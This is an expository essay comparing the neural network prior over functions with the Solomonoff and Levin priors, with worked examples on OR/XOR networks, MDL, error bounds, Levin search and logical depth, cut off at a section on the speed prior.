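# The neural network prior over circuits compared with the Solomonoff and Levin priors

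## Priors, programs, circuits and networks

The function that a neural network computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The neural network prior, written P(f), is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. This probability is far higher for some functions than for others. The theory of computation has two older, related priors, both defined over programs. The Solomonoff prior, which dates from the 1960s, gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2^(-n), however long the program runs. The Levin prior adds the base-2 logarithm of the runtime to n, so slower programs of the same length get less weight.

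A contributor to the LessWrong thread *what are some open exposition problems in ai* asked for an explanation of what the neural network prior is, how it differs from the Solomonoff and Levin priors, and why that matters. The contributor tentatively described the neural network prior as a probability distribution over types of circuits, in which each type's probability is the chance of getting it by sampling weights at random. The contributor also suggested that many circuits would rank high under this prior and low under the Solomonoff prior, or the reverse, partly because the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize long runtimes. To a first approximation, the contributor thought, training selects the highest-prior circuit that scores perfectly on the training data, though many people think the truth is more complicated. If this is roughly right, the prior matters for inner alignment, the problem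 of whether a trained model ends up with the aims its developers intended.

### Why data need a prior

Suppose a learner is trying to identify a function from two bits to one, and has seen that 00 gives 0, 01 gives 1, and 10 gives 1. Of the sixteen possible functions, only two fit these examples. They are OR, which returns 1 when at least one input is 1, and XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one is. The two differ only on 11, so the examples can't determine which is correct.

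A fourth example would settle this case, but the problem grows quickly with the number of input bits. A function of seven bits has a table of 128 rows, and every unseen row doubles the number of functions that fit. The "no free lunch" results in learning theory generalize this point. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) draws the lesson that every learning algorithm must make restrictive assumptions, which make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. These assumptions are the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one function over another that fits the data equally well.

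A prior is a way of writing that preference down as numbers, one weight for each hypothesis before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the weight of f after the data D:

P(f | D) = P(D | f) × P(f) / P(D)

Here P(D | f) is the probability of the data if f is the right function, and P(D) is a constant that makes the results sum to one. OR and XOR both give the three examples probability 1, so the examples don't change the odds between them. A learner who started with 1/16 on each of the sixteen functions still thinks the missing output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In larger tables too, under a uniform prior over all functions, the rows already seen give no information about the rest.

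Probabilities are often easier to work with in bits. A probability p corresponds to −log2(p) bits, so 1/2 is one bit, 1/8 is three, and each further bit halves the probability. If one hypothesis has a prior of three bits and another has a prior of seven, the prior odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the first.

### Programs, circuits and networks

A program is a string of bits that some machine reads as instructions. The standard theoretical machine is the Turing machine. A universal Turing machine takes a code for any Turing machine together with an input, and computes what that machine would have computed. For a fixed universal machine, the Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that consists of 0001 repeated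 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. A sequence of 10,000 coin tosses almost never has such a short program, since fewer than one sequence in a million allows a saving of more than 20 bits. Some programs run forever without producing an answer, and no general procedure can detect this in advance.

A Boolean circuit, unlike some programs, always produces an answer. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (Wyeth and Sturtivant, 2023) defines a circuit as a graph without cycles in which every vertex other than the inputs is a NAND gate, a component that returns 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Each gate acts once, so the circuit finishes in time proportional to the number of gates. The circuit size of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. For example, OR needs three NAND gates and XOR needs four.

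OR is therefore simpler than XOR if circuits are built from NAND gates. If they are built from AND gates, XOR gates and the constant 1, XOR is simpler, because it takes one gate and OR takes three. The choice of gates matters less for large functions, because changing from one complete set to another multiplies the size by at most a constant. But simplicity is always relative to some language of description. Sterkenburg compares this to probability, which is high or low only relative to some distribution.

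A circuit prior is any prior that favours functions with small circuits. In Wyeth and Sturtivant's version, circuits are drawn at random, with smaller ones more likely, and a function's prior probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the circuits that compute it. A function can therefore gain weight by having many circuits as well as by having a small one. Wyeth and Sturtivant also warn that a short program need not yield a small circuit, because the program can run for a long time and a circuit needs gates for every step.

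A neural network is a circuit with real numbers on its wires instead of bits. *Arithmetic Circuits and Neural Networks for Regular Matroids* (2025) defines arithmetic circuits and neural networks side by side. An arithmetic circuit is a graph of gates, each of which applies an operation such as addition, multiplication or maximum to two inputs. In a neural network, each gate, or neuron, takes any number of inputs z_1, z_2, … and returns max(0, w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + …), where the w's are the weights. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) treats networks as real-valued circuits and shows that they can approximately implement circuits built from many kinds of gate. Its measure of complexity counts gates and non-zero weights but not the number of digits each weight needs, which is an important omission when comparing networks with programs in bits.

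The important difference from a Boolean circuit is that the wiring of a network usually stays fixed while the weights select the function. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see this. Let the neurons compute

h_1 = max(0, w_1 a + w_2 b) and h_2 = max(0, w_3 a + w_4 b)

and let the network answer 1 when v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2 is positive and 0 otherwise. With (w_1, w_2) = (1, −1), (w_3, w_4) = (−1, 1) and both v's equal to 1, the network computes XOR. Change the two −1s to 0 and it computes OR. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the map from weights to functions the parameter-function map.

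This network is small enough to work out P(f) by hand. Draw all six weights independently from a normal distribution centred on zero.

- XOR needs both v's to be positive, which has probability 1/4. It then needs one hidden neuron that is active on 10 but not on 11, and another that is active on 01 but not on 11, which has probability 1/32. In all, P(XOR) = 1/128.
- OR can come about in more ways. If both v's are positive it has probability 17/32, and if they have opposite signs (probability 1/2) it has probability 7/48. In all, P(OR) = 1/4 × 17/32 + 1/2 × 7/48 = 79/384.

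OR is about 26 times as likely as XOR (2.3 bits against 7). A learner who used this P(f) as a prior would put about 96% on OR after the same three examples. A prior of 2^(-circuit size) in NAND gates also favours OR, but only by 2 to 1. The exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, since a different layout or distribution of weights would change them, and two input bits are very few. But they illustrate how the neural network prior can favour OR without anyone choosing that, because OR takes up more of the space of weights.

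Training also starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, measures the network's error on a small batch of examples, moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces that error fastest, and repeats this with other batches, often many thousands of times. Because SGD adjusts the weights step by step instead of drawing them at random until they fit the data, P(f) doesn't automatically describe trained networks. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) states that P(f) should inform the inductive bias of SGD as long as SGD is a good enough approximation to Bayesian inference with P(f) as the prior.

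### Description length as a prior

Minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, starts from codes instead of probabilities. The rule is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to state the data with its help. Grünwald illustrates it with a curve through scattered points. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, so nothing remains to be said about the data, but its coefficients are expensive to write down. A straight line is cheap to state and leaves large errors to spell out. The total is lowest somewhere between them.

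The link with priors comes from prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader knows where each one ends. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 form a prefix code with lengths L of 1, 2 and 2. Their weights 2^(-L) are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to one. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of a prefix code never sum to more than one, so any set of prefix code lengths can serve as a prior. Conversely, for any prior P there is a prefix code that uses −log2 P(H) bits for hypothesis H, up to rounding. If the data part likewise uses −log2 P(D | H) bits, the total length is −log2 [P(H) × P(D | H)], so the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability has the shortest total length.

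MDL in this form still differs from Bayesian inference because it keeps only one hypothesis, whereas a Bayesian predicts with all of them, each according to its weight. As with OR and XOR, L(H) depends on the choice of code, and the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another. Grünwald regards this as the weak spot of the two-part rule.

When the data contain no noise and the learner considers only functions that fit them exactly, the second term drops out and the rule becomes "take the shortest function that fits". Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate the standard guarantee for this case. If the true function has a description of L bits and the learner sees n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen function errs on at most a fraction

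(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

of new examples from the same source. For a 100-bit function, about 7,400 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

The guarantee applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues point out that two description languages can lead the learner to two different functions that both have a good guarantee but disagree on other kinds of input. Their example is a language model that solves a problem in parts, with access to all of its earlier working. If an intermediate value happened to equal the final answer throughout training, "copy that value" is a shorter rule than doing the calculation, so MDL selects it. The model then does well on problems like those it trained on but can fail when given one of the parts alone.

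### Two meanings of "type of circuit"

The LessWrong contributor's phrase "types of circuits" doesn't specify when two circuits count as the same type. On a functional reading, circuits are the same type if they compute the same function. P(f) groups circuits this way, since it sums over every weight setting that yields f. On a mechanistic reading, they must also compute it by the same mechanism. For example, the two-neuron network can compute OR with one neuron that responds to both inputs while the other does nothing, or with a separate neuron for each input, and P(OR) includes both mechanisms.

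Trained networks differ in this way too. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and found that small changes in the training settings or initial weights led to qualitatively different algorithms. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer by replacing the activity of chosen units with their activity on a different input. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

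The number of mechanisms, however, depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Zhong and colleagues treat the two algorithms they named Clock and Pizza as different, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of one procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, differing only at a lower level. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a related difficulty within single networks that were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Defining a prior over mechanisms would first require deciding which differences count, and there is no agreed criterion for this.

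A function of a few bits raises no such problem, because its output table identifies it completely. This is probably one reason why most measurements concern the functional reading. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), for example, drew the weights of a network 10^8 times and recorded which function of seven bits the network computed each time. Such a count gives the odds of a function but not of the mechanism behind it. The mechanism matters for some purposes, such as the safety audits that He and colleagues mention, which look for a hidden mechanism behind harmless behaviour.

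## Solomonoff's prior: programs weighted by length, 1960–1978

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher in artificial intelligence, wanted a general method for predicting how a sequence of symbols produced by an unknown process will continue. History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory* dates his first account of it to a Caltech conference in 1960, and his two-part paper to March and June 1964. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposes four models of prediction, one of which gives a sequence a prior probability according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Solomonoff acknowledged that the paper contained few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the idea precise in 1970 and 1971, and Solomonoff proved the central theorem about its accuracy in 1978.

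### Weights from coin tosses

The modern definition uses a monotone Turing machine. This machine reads its program from one tape and writes its output on another, bit by bit, and it can't erase anything it has written. Suppose that a universal machine of this kind gets the results of fair coin tosses as its program. The Solomonoff prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes it as a sum:

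M(x) = Σ 2^(-length of p)

The sum runs over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x. A program is minimal if no proper prefix of it already produces x.

For example, suppose that exactly three minimal programs have an output beginning with 0101, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits. Then M(0101) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. If the 3-bit program next prints 0 and the other two print 1, all without reading further input, the predicted probability of 0 is 2/3, because the 3-bit program has twice the combined weight of the other two.

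If each of the 2^n strings of n bits counted as a separate program with weight 2^(-n), the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Self-delimiting programs avoid this. Each program encodes where it ends, so the programs form a prefix code and the Kraft inequality applies. A given run of coin tosses can start with at most one program, so the probabilities 2^(-length of p) add up to at most 1.

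The predicted probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, since some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more. These programs contribute to M(x) but to neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is smaller than M(x). Mathematicians call such a function a semi-measure. Solomonoff rescaled the two predictions so that they add up to 1, and Hutter does the same.

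M can also be described as a weighted average of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that gives probabilities for the next bit, and its weight is 2^(-length of its code). Solomonoff induction predicts with this average and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that the coin-toss definition and the weighted average give the same family of priors.

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) adapts Solomonoff's method from a single growing sequence to pairs of inputs and labels. Each program receives an input and returns a probability for the label, so the prior is over functions, like P(f).

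### Equal weights for all programs

Bushnaq shows that Solomonoff's preference for short programs, expressed by the factor 2^(-length), also appears when every program has equal weight, as long as the machine ignores the bits it doesn't need. The preference therefore doesn't have to be added by hand.

Take all the strings of 20 bits and give each one the weight 2^(-20). Suppose that the shortest program for a function f has 8 bits. Any 20-bit string that starts with those 8 bits computes f, whatever the other 12 bits are. There are 2^12 such strings, so the share of f is

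2^12 / 2^20 = 2^(-8)

A function whose shortest program has 15 bits leaves only 5 of the 20 bits free, so its share is about 2^(-15). A function whose shortest program has 8 bits is 128 times as likely, though the set-up has no explicit penalty for length. Both shares may be somewhat larger, because other programs may compute the same function. A function that needs more than 20 bits gets no weight, so the fixed length must be at least the length of the shortest program for the right answer.

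OR had a similar advantage over XOR in the weights of the two-neuron network.

### Many programs imply a short one

The shortest program for x contributes 2^(-K(x)) to the prior by itself. In principle a string could also gain a lot of weight from a great many long programs, in the way that a function can gain weight from having many circuits. Levin's coding theorem rules this out for programs. Let m(x) be the total weight of the programs that print exactly x and then halt. Then

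−log2 m(x) = K(x), up to a constant

where the constant depends on the machine but not on x. The reason is that a computer can approach m(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. This is enough to build a prefix code in which x has a codeword of about −log2 m(x) bits. A fixed decoder followed by that codeword is a program for x, so K(x) can't be much larger than the length of the codeword. Any string with many programs therefore has a short one too.

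−log2 M(x) matches K(x) less closely, because a program for M only has to print something that begins with x. A short program that prints zeros forever counts toward every string of zeros, so M never falls below a fixed value on such strings. A program that halts after exactly n zeros has to specify n, which takes about log2 n bits for most n. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) write in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that −log2 M(x) is typically slightly below K(x). Sterkenburg notes that even a version of K defined for monotone machines does not match −log2 M(x) to within a constant.

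### Dominance and the error bound

The most important property of M is dominance. For every computable probability distribution ρ and every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(-K(ρ) − c) × ρ(x)

where c depends only on the machine. The coin tosses have a probability of about 2^(-K(ρ)) of spelling out a program for ρ, and the later tosses can supply whatever randomness ρ needs. So M never gives a string much less probability than ρ does, if ρ has a short description.

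Dominance limits how much worse M can do than any computable predictor ρ. Suppose a predictor's loss is −log2 p bits whenever it gave probability p to the bit that occurred. On any sequence, M's total loss exceeds ρ's by at most K(ρ) + c bits. If ρ takes 100 bits to describe, the excess is at most 100 + c bits, however long the sequence runs.

If the data come from a computable distribution μ, dominance also limits the total squared error of the predictions. The derivation takes four steps and is essentially the argument that *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* presents as a simplification of Solomonoff's 1978 proof. Let y and z be the probabilities that μ and the rescaled M, respectively, give to the next bit being 1, given the bits so far.

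1. At each step, a standard inequality relates the squared difference to the relative entropy, which measures how far z is from y:

   2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z))

2. Average both sides over data from μ and add up the first n steps. The logarithms on the right combine into the logarithm of a product, and the product of the step-by-step probabilities is the probability of the whole string. The right side becomes the average of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) over strings x of length n.

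3. By dominance, μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^(K(μ) + c). Its natural logarithm is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, up to a constant.

4. Divide by 2. The expected sum of all the squared errors (y − z)² is at most

   K(μ) ln 2 / 2, up to a constant.

The bound does not depend on the number of steps n, so it also holds for an infinite sequence. With K(μ) = 100 bits, the total is at most about 35, if the constant is small enough to ignore. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that if the total is C, the expected number of predictions that miss by more than ε is at most C/ε². For the 100-bit source, M misses by more than 0.1 at most about 3,470 times on average. The bound does not restrict when these misses happen, and some may come very late.

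Hutter also bounds the number of wrong guesses. Write H for K(μ) ln 2, again up to a constant, and E for the expected number of errors of a predictor who knows μ. A predictor using M makes fewer than

H + √(2EH)

additional errors. If μ produces one definite sequence, then E = 0, and for K(μ) = 100 the predictor makes fewer than about 69 errors in all. If the source is noisy and even the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, M adds at most about 1,250.

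These results differ from the guarantee for MDL in the first section, which covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. Bushnaq points out that his version for inputs and labels makes no assumption about how the inputs arise. Even if the kind of input changes halfway through, the total error stays within the limit as long as a single program still gives the labels, although the predictor may make some of its errors just after the change.

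### Rissanen's MDL: one hypothesis instead of all

Rissanen published MDL in the same year as Solomonoff's error bound. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Rissanen said the idea came from Solomonoff's work, which he wanted to apply to classical statistics. MDL replaces the universal machine with a computable code that the statistician chooses.

MDL, which keeps one hypothesis instead of a weighted average, has a weaker guarantee. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* considers independent tosses of a biased coin, where each hypothesis is a possible value of the bias. If the true value has a complexity of K bits, the general bound on the total squared error is of order K for the weighted average and of order 2^K for MDL. For K = 20, these are about 20 and about a million. Both are upper limits, so MDL can do much better in a particular case. But the weighted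 average is safer when a slightly shorter wrong hypothesis happens to fit the early data.

### Runtime never enters

The formula for M includes each program's length but not its runtime. Two 30-bit programs both have a weight of 2^(-30), even if one finishes in a thousand steps and the other needs 10^100. The Levin prior gives them very different weights. The omission of runtime is also one premise of later arguments that M gives substantial weight to programs containing agents with their own aims.

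Ignoring runtime is one reason why no algorithm can compute M. Suppose that someone runs every program for a billion steps, and those that have printed x have a combined weight of 2^(-30), but a 5-bit program is still running. If it eventually prints x, the true value is more than 2^25 times the current estimate, and no general method can determine in advance whether it will. Running the programs for longer can only raise the estimate, which approaches M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is. The predictions are even harder to compute because each one is a ratio of two such values, and the estimate of a ratio can rise or fall as the calculation continues. Sterkenburg proves that no algorithm can approach the predictions steadily from below.

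A time limit makes the calculation possible but gives up universality. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the underlying argument in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by calculating its prediction at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. So no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence, however it treats runtime. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a rival that succeeds on this sequence, by confidently predicting the opposite, takes about as long to run as the predictor it beats.

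In a 2009 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff maintained that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Bushnaq gives this some support by limiting the programs to a fixed amount of time and memory and deriving a weaker bound. The limited mixture predicts as well as any program within the limits, apart from a penalty equal to that program's description length, so if some efficient program predicts the data well, the mixture will too.

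An approximation to the full mixture can do well on average and still do badly in particular environments. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor whose expected loss, on data from the mixture itself, is within η bits of the best possible. Suppose that some opening string has a probability of 2^(-20) under the mixture, and that one environment always produces it. Replacing the next 10,000 predictions after that opening with fifty-fifty guesses adds at most one bit of loss per prediction, and only when the opening occurs, so it raises the expected loss by less than 0.01 bits. In that environment, however, all 10,000 predictions are uninformative.

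Li and Teng prove that the total error can reach the order of η × 2^(K(μ)) in this way for infinitely many environments μ. When the error is averaged over environments by prior weight, the additional error is only of order η. They suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks overall but poorly in rare situations. However, the theorem concerns the worst approximation that a given η allows, and real training may not produce such errors.

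### The choice of machine

Everything so far has assumed a fixed universal machine. Solomonoff discussed the effect of this choice in 1964 and proved the first version of what is now the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal machines. U can imitate V by first reading a translator of c bits, so any program for V becomes a program for U that is c bits longer. Hence, for every object, K measured on U is at most c bits more than K measured on V. The translator doesn't depend on the object or on the amount of data.

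This makes the choice of machine unimportant for very long sequences, because the values that two fixed machines give for complexity divided by length converge as the sequence grows. For a single finite object, however, the choice can make an arbitrarily large difference. For example, any patternless table of 128 output bits defines a function of seven bits. Suppose a machine V prints this table when its program begins with 0, and behaves like U on the rest of the program when it begins with 1. V is universal and gives this function a prior of at least 1/2, yet it still gives every other function half the prior that U does.

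V is contrived, but ordinary machines raise the same difficulty for small functions. A program can list the 128-bit truth table of a seven-bit function, so no such function has a complexity much above 128 bits. If the translator between two programming languages takes 1,000 bits, the invariance theorem doesn't limit how differently the two languages rank these functions. Researchers have measured P(f) mostly for networks that compute functions of about this size.

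The constant is at least bounded. An additional 1,000 bits in K(μ) raise the limit on the total squared error over an infinite sequence by about 347. This increase is small for a predictor that processes billions of bits, but large for a learner with a few hundred examples.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the objection has force, granting that any prior can count as a simplicity bias because every prior corresponds to some code. They respond by replacing simplicity with accessibility. They give the universal machine a second tape, q, holding all the information available to the predictor, such as software libraries, data sets and the contents of the web. A method is accessible if a short program can find or build it from the contents of q. For example, a person who knows where to find *Hamlet* can point to it in three words, whereas someone without that access needs the whole text. If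 a more suitable machine is available, q contains a description of it, and a program needs only a short address to switch to it.

One of their examples is a function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The data show that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both f(x) = x and

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fit these data, but the first gives 0 for the input 0 and the second gives 9. It is easy to write a program that settles on the first function after a single example. No accessible program would pick out the second before all three examples have arrived, since its formula contains them.

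Ebtekar and colleagues' main theorem limits how much another predictor can outperform M^q, Solomonoff's predictor with access to q. On any data x, the advantage is at most the amount of information about x that the other predictor's code contains and q doesn't, up to a constant. This is stronger than a bound by description length because the bound excludes information unrelated to the data. For example, adding a million random bits to a predictor's code makes its description much longer but gives it no advantage if those bits are unrelated to x. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data that wasn't available before. They conclude that no realistic alternative can do substantially better than M^q.

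The reply works best for an ideal predictor with unlimited time. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between computing time and data outside their analysis, and M^q is just as uncomputable as M. Sterkenburg criticizes the step from this ideal to predictors that someone can run. Every such predictor corresponds to some computable measure of description length, so it has some simplicity bias. For any computable method, one can also choose a universal machine and resource limits that make the method an approximation to Solomonoff's. Calling a learning algorithm an approximation of Solomonoff induction is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the machine.

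Sterkenburg also doubts that brevity explains why Solomonoff's predictor succeeds. The convergence proofs need only dominance, which a mixture has as long as every hypothesis gets some positive weight. The weights 2^(-length) affect the size of the bound, but other positive weights would also eventually lead to the right predictions. Feeding the machine biased coin tosses can define the same family of priors, and program length then no longer determines the weight. I think this counts against using the theorem as a general justification of Occam's razor, though a learner with limited data still has good reason to care about the size of the bound.

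*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* found that P(f) for functions of seven bits roughly follows 2^(-K̃), where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. Sterkenburg thinks this identifies one particular bias, tied to one type of compressor, and that the useful next step is to find out which kinds of data it suits. Ebtekar and colleagues instead cite the result as an indication that networks may have a simplicity bias in universal terms, but they leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs.

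## Levin's search and the speed prior: charging for runtime, 1973–2016

The standard way of adding runtime to Solomonoff's prior grew out of work on search. In 1973 Levin published *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, which contains a theorem about the fastest way to search for an unknown answer. The time this search takes depends on both the length and the runtime of the program that produces the answer. The logarithm of that time is the Levin complexity, Kt.

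In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem or predicting the Higgs boson?* (2022), Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found the idea of an optimal search too abstract and was more interested in the other main result of Levin's 1973 paper, that certain search problems are as hard as any. That result is now known as NP-completeness. Levin submitted the paper only after he ran into trouble with the Soviet authorities and friends advised him to publish while he still could. The paper doesn't prove the search theorem, and *The Levin Translation* (2024) notes that Russian papers of the time were famous for leaving out proofs.

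### Universal search

The theorem covers problems whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. Factoring a large number is an example, because you can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces Levin's search with an example of two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both in parallel, each at half speed, and stop when either returns a correct answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone. Levin's search does the same with all programs, but gives a program of length l a 2^(-l) share of the time, because infinitely many programs can't have equal shares. If the programs form a prefix code, the shares add up to at most 1.

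Levin's paper doesn't describe a procedure, but later accounts such as *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* divide the search into phases. In phase i = 1, 2, 3, …, the searcher

1. takes every program whose length l is at most i,
2. runs it from the beginning for 2^(i−l) steps, and
3. checks any output, stopping if it solves the problem.

In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program runs for 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program for one step. Phase 21 doubles these times and adds the 21-bit programs.

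Suppose that a program of length l solves the problem in t steps, including the check. The search succeeds at the latest in the first phase that gives this program t steps. This is the smallest i for which 2^(i−l) ≥ t, or, with logarithms to base 2,

i ≥ l + log t

By the Kraft inequality, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, so phases 1 to i together take fewer than 2^(i+1). Since i is less than l + log t + 1, the whole search takes fewer than

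4 × 2^l × t

steps. The logarithm of this limit is l + log t, plus a constant of two bits. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps turns up in phase 20, after at most about 2.1 million steps in all. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, count i × 2^i steps for phase i, because their version tries every string of each length and not only the members of a prefix code.

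For a given problem, the factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the input, so no program can beat the search by more than a constant factor, even on particular inputs. But if the best program has 100 bits, that constant is about 10^30. Levin points out that every bit the programming language wastes doubles the search time, and he asks whether a sufficiently economical language could keep the constant small. He suspects that human brains have something of this kind built in. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether the exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial.

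Hutter found another way to avoid the constant factor. According to *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (2026), his algorithm takes at most five times the proven time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, not counting the time to compute that limit and an additive constant. Hutter concedes that this additive constant is even larger than the factor it replaces.

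### Levin complexity and the Levin prior

The Levin complexity of a string x is the lowest value of l + log t among the programs that print it:

Kt(x) = min (l + log t)

Levin's search tries answers in order of increasing Kt rather than their own length. This matters because, as Levin notes, a short proof can be harder to find than a longer one.

The Levin prior gives x the weight 2^(-Kt(x)). The contribution of a single program is

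2^(-(l + log t)) = 2^(-l) / t

Doubling the runtime therefore adds one bit to a program's total, the same as making the program one bit longer. A thousand steps add about 10 bits, a million add about 20, and 10^100 add about 332. Two 30-bit programs that take a thousand steps and 10^100 steps have totals of about 40 and 362 bits.

Unlike K, Kt is computable. A program that contains x and copies it out gives an upper limit on Kt(x), and only finitely many combinations of program and runtime fall below that limit. A search can try them all, although this generally takes exponential time. *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* cites a 2024 proof by Brandt that no algorithm can solve the decision problem for Kt in linear time. This proven lower bound is far below the exponential time the search generally takes.

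Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* uses "Solomonoff-Levin distribution" for the prior based on program length alone, which is different from the Levin prior. Sterkenburg similarly titled a chapter of his thesis "The Solomonoff-Levin measure". Levin's name is included in both because of his work on M.

Filan and colleagues define a version of the Levin prior that, like M, adds up all the minimal programs whose output begins with x:

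S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(-l) / t

This version gives extra weight to strings with many programs. The sum may differ from the weight of the best single program by more than a constant factor. Levin's coding theorem doesn't rule this out, because the short program constructed in its proof may run for an extremely long time.

### Two programs for one string

Suppose two programs print the n-bit string that records whether each number from 1 to n is prime. The first is 60 bits long, tests each number by dividing it by smaller ones, and takes n² steps. The second, a sieve, is 80 bits long, crosses out the multiples of each prime, and takes n steps. These step counts are simplified to keep the arithmetic easy.

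| Program | Length | Runtime | Cost under Solomonoff's prior | Cost under Levin's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 60 bits | n² | 60 | 60 + 2 log n |
| Sieve | 80 bits | n | 80 | 80 + log n |

The Solomonoff prior gives the division program 2^20 times the weight of the sieve, or about a million times, for every n. Under the Levin prior, the two programs have equal weight when log n = 20, so n is about 1.05 million. At that point the division program takes 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, and the sieve takes about a million. The division program has more weight for shorter strings, and the sieve has more for longer ones. In general, if a slow program is d bits shorter than a fast one, the fast one has more weight under the Levin prior once the slow one takes more than 2^d times as long.

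Both priors give a lookup table little weight. The table contains the whole string, so at n = 2^20 it is more than a million bits long, while the division program and the sieve each score 100 bits under the Levin prior. Copying the table is fast, but the Levin prior adds only the logarithm of runtime to program length, so the speed makes up little of the difference.

### Logical depth

Any program needs at least n steps to print n bits. This minimum adds log n bits to the Levin complexity of every n-bit string, so it doesn't affect the ranking of strings of the same length. The Solomonoff and Levin priors differ substantially only on strings whose short programs all run for much longer than n steps.

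In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett introduced logical depth, a measure that identifies these strings. A lecture from Complexity Explorer describes it as the time it takes to reproduce a string from its shortest description. A more robust definition also considers programs up to s bits longer than the shortest, and uses the fastest of them. A string then doesn't count as deep if a slightly longer program can print it quickly.

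Very regular strings and random strings are both shallow. A very short program can print a million zeros, while printing the results of a million coin tosses usually requires a very long one, but both programs can finish in roughly a million steps. Bennett wanted a measure that separates systems in which complex behaviour has occurred from systems that are merely capable of it, and the ability to carry out any computation shows only that a system is capable.

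A string's depth limits how close the Solomonoff and Levin priors can be on it. Suppose every program for the string within s bits of the shortest takes at least d steps. Length plus log runtime is then at least K + log d for each of these programs and more than K + s for every longer one. Kt is the minimum of this sum over all programs for the string, so it exceeds K by at least the smaller of s and log d.

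For example, suppose that a 100-bit program computes the state of a row of 1,000 cells after 2^50 updates by a simple rule, and that there is no shortcut. If each update takes about 2^10 steps, the runtime is 2^60 steps. The program then has a weight of 2^-100 under the Solomonoff prior and 2^-160 under the Levin prior. But a program that copies the state from a table would have a Levin weight of only about 2^-1010, so the long computation is still by far the better explanation under that prior. The table would have more weight only if the computation took more than about 2^910 steps.

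### Schmidhuber's speed prior

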